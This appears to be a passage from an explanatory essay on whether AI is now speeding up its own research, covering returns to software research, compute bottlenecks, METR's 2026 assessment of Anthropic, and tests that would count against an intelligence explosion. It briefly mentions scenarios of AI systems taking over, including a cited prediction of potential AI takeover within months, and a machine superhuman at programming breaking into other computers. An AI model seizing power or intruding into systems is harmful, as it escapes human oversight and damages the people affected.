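| Elasticity above 1 | Before growth accelerates, though it may change suddenly | Explosive growth from cheaper computing alone |
| Faster productivity growth | Late, after businesses have adopted AI | A slow, economy-wide transition already under way |
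| Rising capital share | Late, as machines replace workers | A transition in which machines already do most of the work |
| Faster wage growth | Late, and only while people remain useful | Nordhaus's version, in which workers stay employed as output soars |

None of these results would be much evidence against the possibility of superhuman machines, or against a rapid takeover by machines that gained power without first selling their services. Positive signs also need careful interpretation, since a year of 5% productivity growth might only be a rebound from a recession. Several such years across many industries, with falling prices for computing and a rapidly growing capital share, would be strong evidence that Nordhaus's conclusion no longer held.

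## Is AI research now speeding itself up?

An intelligence explosion could begin inside AI companies without affecting economic statistics, so early evidence of one has to come from measuring the research itself. This is also the most direct test of Good's argument. If Good is right, progress should keep accelerating as AI does more of the work of improving AI. If it doesn't, either ideas are getting harder to find too quickly or something other than researchers is in short supply.

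### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles out

The deciding number is the returns to software research, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many of them fit on the chips, so they do twice as much research. With no parallel penalty (λ = 1), each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, and the laboratory gets through research twice as fast. The doubling therefore takes

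2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. That is about 0.89 at *r* = 1.2 and 1.35 at *r* = 0.7.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from Forethought, start with a doubling that takes one month. From there, the formula gives these times:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First five doublings together |
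|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 100 days | 300 days |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days | 152 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 days | 122 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 5 days | 74 days |

At *r* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months, though physical limits would stop the process long before it got that far. At *r* = 0.7, progress would slow over time, but software would still become 32 times as efficient in ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this gain with a year of progress at the present rate from software, chips and spending combined.

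Full automation could also bring a large one-off speed-up, whatever the value of *r*. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that a sudden supply of AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. The chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon millions. But the first automated researchers might be very inefficient. If a copy had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

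Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, gives a wide range for the size of this jump in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He starts from a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that human researchers achieve efficiency gains of about 400% a year. Ten times as many researchers might raise that to 4,000% if many easy improvements remain that nobody has had time to look for. If people already find most of the practical ones, it might only reach 800%, or even 480%.

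Even a large jump in the pace of progress is therefore poor evidence that *r* is above 1. The pace would have to keep rising afterwards without extra chips or money.

### Is the loop strong enough?

The value of *r* describes how software improves in response to research, whether humans or AIs do it, so the history of human research offers some guidance. Eth and Davidson collect Epoch AI's central estimates: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve the satisfiability problem. They give most weight to computer vision and conclude that *r* is probably above 1.

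Their case depends on counting researchers as the only input. Laboratories were also buying far more computing power for experiments in those years, and if that produced much of the progress, the same record implies a lower *r*. Forethought's later model used a median of 1.2, only slightly above the value of 1 that *r* must exceed for progress to accelerate.

These calculations hold the supply of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Here,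 as in Solomonoff's model, a singularity is the date at which growth becomes infinite and the equations break down. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated at the start, which today's laboratories have not achieved.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the loop as it is now, while people still do much of the work. Progress in AI can sustain its own acceleration if

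return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

is greater than 1. The return to research plays the same part as *r*, and the paper puts it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have been tripling every year. It measures capability in points on Epoch's index, where a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double the research effort, which works out at about 15% for each point.

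The best available estimate is that each additional point a model scores raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. According to the paper, fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but the effect of each point is probably rising.

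The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress, as a little arithmetic shows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort each point must add |
|---|---|
| 3 times (the paper's figure) | 15% |
| 6 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The paper cites one estimate of 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. At that rate, a true fourfold gain would already meet the threshold. A twofold gain, at about 4% a point, would fall short on every row. Research effort may also be growing much faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again.

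Ramez Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, while the economists' figures put it at less than twice as strong. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR that the link they are least sure of is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models improve. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

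### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

If a thousand times as many researchers share the same number of chips, most of them may be unable to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, frames this problem in terms of the elasticity of substitution, the measure that Nordhaus used for capital and labour. Here it measures how easily research effort can replace computing power, which researchers can partly do by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion driven by software alone remains possible, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, research effort meets a ceiling however many researchers there are. A software explosion would then be possible only if a constant number of human researchers could have caused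 one anyway, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The ceiling might still be high. Suppose researchers and chips start with equal shares of the cost. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely many researchers could at most double the research effort. At 0.8, they could multiply it by 16, which would be a large one-off speed-up.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite answers. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that computing power and researchers replace each other easily. But the leading models also grew, so the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and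 Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers can't make up for a lack of experiments.

We can't tell from the data which answer is right. Nobody had published how much computing power each laboratory used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the laboratory used for training. Under that assumption, every laboratory could always run the same number of experiments at the frontier, which comes close to assuming the second answer. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it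 had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms could get round the shortage of chips by reducing the computing each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more experiments each year. Whitfill and Wu's second model leaves out this benefit, because the same algorithms also let a laboratory build a stronger leading AI model, and an experiment at the new frontier uses as many chips as before. The dispute therefore depends on how well small experiments predict results at full size. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable past improvements helped most at large scale, which favours the pessimists.

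A laboratory could test this directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, using AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. An even cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### What AI systems do in the laboratories

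According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from 1% in March, with people supervising only the general direction. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if they are accurate, they measure Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people spent all their time on the other 74% without its help, research would go about 35% faster. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly or help substantially with the part that people still lead.

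OpenAI reported in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a different reading of the company's data by Naam, who argued that AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. This is compatible with a large speed-up, because an engineer who steps in for ten minutes during a six-hour task still saves most of the time. It is better evidence against the idea that AI research can already run without people.

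Agents do best when they can measure their progress with a score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a common forum. In 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, they closed 97% of a gap in performance. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. The agents had far more working time, but it cost only about $22 an hour.

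Open-ended research has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that writing and running the code was no longer the main difficulty.

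Claude models also show signs of better judgement. Anthropic took difficult points in real research sessions and compared the next step Claude proposed with the one a human researcher had chosen. Claude models from 2025 did better about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. The test covered only the difficult points, though, and choosing one good step is much easier than choosing a line of research worth a year's work.

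### METR's study of Anthropic

The most informative measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

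METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. On these figures, the pace without AI's extra help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

Progress in methods may have sped up by more than the index did. Ho and colleagues' comparison of Llama models suggested that better hardware used to supply about half of all progress. If that is right and hardware's contribution hasn't changed, better methods must now be adding capability about 2.8 times as fast as before.

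The result has serious weaknesses. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and many of the tests have clear answers, unlike much real work (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, the measurements overstate Anthropic's progress.

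Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report of Anthropic's own.

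The acceleration shows up mainly in models the public has never used. METR had the scores of three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. This helps to explain why Naam found no acceleration in September and METR found a doubling in November. Anthropic had published lower estimates of at least 1.5 times in the report on one model and then about 1.7 times in another.

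Staff surveys gave far higher figures. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the figure from a few months earlier. If the newer figure were accurate and progress had only doubled, most of the extra work would have gone into things that don't improve the models, or been held up by a shortage of chips. But people judge their own productivity badly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cited the organisation's research on how hard it is to get reliable answers from such surveys. An early 2025 METR experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower, although they believed it had made them faster.

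Even taken literally, the twelvefold figure may not be enough for the loop to sustain itself. If the internal model is 25 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a twelvefold gain is about 10% a point, compounded, which is close to the earlier 9% and still short of the 15% the loop needs.

METR's result is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one company, but much weaker evidence that *r* is above 1. A loop with an *r* of 0.7 would also speed up while AI was taking over more of the work, and then slow down. The result still counts somewhat in favour of an explosion, because some informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

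### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, accepts that AI is improving AI but doesn't expect a fast takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he writes that an explosion needs a closed loop, in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last and nothing is lost along the way. He expects losses at several points:

- Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error in predicting text. The best human researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with a better score isn't always more useful.
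- Extra agents add less and less. Copies of similar models tend to try similar things, and a person who can direct three or four agents well may struggle with 30, let alone 300.
- Chips are expensive, so people will go on arguing about which projects get them, however good the agents become.

He compares the present excitement with the enthusiasm for "AutoML" during his doctorate. AutoML software searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do much more than AutoML did, but not to find the new approaches that a further leap would need.

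Even small losses can stop an explosion if *r* is close to 1. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last. If duplicated work and queues for chips mean that a doubling of efficiency raises useful research by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2, each doubling takes about 5% longer than the one before. At *r* = 3, the same loss would hardly matter, since each doubling needs only 1.26 times as much research. Lambert's argument is therefore strong if Forethought's median estimate is right and weak if *r* is much higher.

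One of Lambert's readers replied that better models will produce better training data, particularly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the results. In a related argument quoted by Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving research problems in about three years. He thinks a very persistent system can find many easy improvements in both fields. The comparison is weaker where checking takes a lot of time and computing power. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly, but finding out whether a new design works at full size may take thousands of chips and several weeks.

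METR's team reported no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to stop further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence against Lambert's view, but Anthropic removed the supporting analysis. A doubling of the pace in 2026 would also fit his view, because he predicted that the year would feel like a huge step as AI smoothed out the whole process of building models, and that the gains from this would then run out. His view would not fit another doubling in 2027 and a third after that.

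*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a simple example of how such a spurt could end. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the gain to a factor of two, though the loop could look self-sustaining until it reaches that limit.

The loop might also keep accelerating only in a narrow field, with AI systems becoming far better at designing algorithms, mathematics and programming but not much better at work where results are hard to check. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most tasks without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. In many cases the data don't exist, and the essay claims that simulations couldn't replace them. If this is right, an intelligence explosion could happen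 without soon producing an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. A machine that was superhuman only at programming could still do great damage, for example by breaking into other computers.

### Which results would count against an explosion?

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide for a small change in the estimate to mean much. If the next estimate were 1.7, progress might have slowed, or nothing might have changed. A useful test needs at least a year of further data and a record of how much research AI was doing.

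| Result | Period | What it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| The pace falls back to less than 1.3 times its 2024–25 rate, while AI comes to lead most of the research | Two years | An explosion driven by software, strongly |
| Each added index point raises research output by less than 5%, with no upward trend | The next 15 to 20 points, or about a year | Self-sustaining acceleration in the near future |
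| Ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips speed up progress by less than 20% | One experiment lasting several months | A software explosion, but not one that also speeds up chip production |
| With research fully automated and chips fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last | Five doublings, or up to about a year | An *r* above 1, almost decisively |

The first result would be the easiest to obtain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a probability of 0.1 if a software explosion is possible within a few years and 0.5 if it isn't. Someone who thought such an explosion had a 50% chance of being possible would lower that to about 17% after seeing the result. If the pace stayed at twice its old rate, they should lower their estimate by much less, because a steady doubling might be a one-off gain or the early part of a slow acceleration.

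Some believers have made predictions that could be proved wrong sooner. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted after METR's report that there would be very rapid progress and a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. If progress in late 2027 were no faster than in late 2026, that would be strong evidence against such a short timetable, but only weak evidence against an explosion in the 2030s.

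Outsiders can't apply most of these tests without more information. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that laboratories publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The September paper on automating AI research proposes requiring companies to report similar figures.

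If AI laboratories deliberately slowed down, the results would be harder to interpret. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to do so. If laboratories ran fewer experiments for that reason, progress could fall back to its old pace even with an *r* well above 1. Researchers would then have to compare progress with the number of experiments run, or they would mistake the deliberate slowdown for evidence that the loop is weak.
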